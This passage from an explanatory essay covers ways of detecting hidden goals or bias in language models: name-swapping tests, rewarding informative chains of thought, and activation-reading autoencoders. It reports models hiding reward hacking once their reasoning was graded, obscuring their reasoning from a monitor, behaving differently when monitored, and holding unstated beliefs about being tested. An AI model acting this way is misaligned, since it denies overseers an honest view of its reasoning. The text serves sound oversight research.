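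Suppose they make 20 runs, half with each version of the file. A fair model's choices should follow the facts, so it should pick Northgate about ten times. The chance that it would pick Northgate 16 or more times is at most about 0.6%. Twenty runs can therefore reveal a bias that a careful reader of one chain of thought would miss.

Rephrasing a question is a weaker test for hidden goals. It detects models whose answers depend on wording, as when Arcuschin and colleagues reversed the two things being compared. But a model with a goal of helping Northgate would recommend it consistently, however someone phrased the question. To expose the goal, researchers have to reverse who benefits, so they need some idea of what the goal might be.

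Accountability is harder to apply to language models. People who know in advance that they will have to justify a judgment are less swayed by first impressions. The closest equivalent in training is to grade a model's reasoning, but in the small experiment at Google, this mainly made the reasoning less open about reward hacking. Telling a model that someone will check its work may also improve only the work it expects someone to check. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI found models sometimes performed differently when they were being monitored.

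Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to reward clearer reasoning without grading it against a monitor's verdict. Their method rewards chains of thought that are informative about the model's own output. In the notation used earlier, one way to write this is

$$I(a; c \mid q) = H(a \mid q) - H(a \mid q, c),$$

which measures how much reading the chain $c$ reduces uncertainty about the answer $a$ to question $q$. They tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. For models without this kind of damage, it made unsafe responses easier to predict.

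The method works better against decorative reasoning than against steered reasoning. Claude's derivation in the trigonometry problem ended at the suggested answer of 4, so a reader could predict Claude's answer from it perfectly but would be misled about why the derivation went that way. Rewarding informativeness could therefore make a steered chain more useful for predicting what a model will do without revealing the model's goal.

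### Reading the network directly

Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activations, which has no good equivalent in everyday human criticism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activation.

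Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This is close to what the argument about hidden goals requires, since an unstated belief can affect behavior, but a belief about the situation isn't a goal. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data.

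The descriptions can still be wrong. The training doesn't explicitly reward them for being true, and a language model writes them, so they may include plausible details that don't affect the reconstruction. Gazzaniga's split-brain patient also gave a fluent account of an action whose cause he couldn't see. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt to see whether the behavior changed.

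*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on tools like these. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work. It now favors research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

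For the same reason, Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) is cautious about monitoring in general because many techniques are new and researchers poorly understand their limits.

Reading activations may also work better for detecting goals than for detecting tilts. A model that pursues Northgate's interests across many tasks probably needs some internal representation of Northgate as the thing to help, and a tool might find it. A slight tilt toward mentioning Northgate's strengths needs no such representation. It may consist only of small differences in probability at each step, which researchers can detect more directly by swapping the names and counting the answers.
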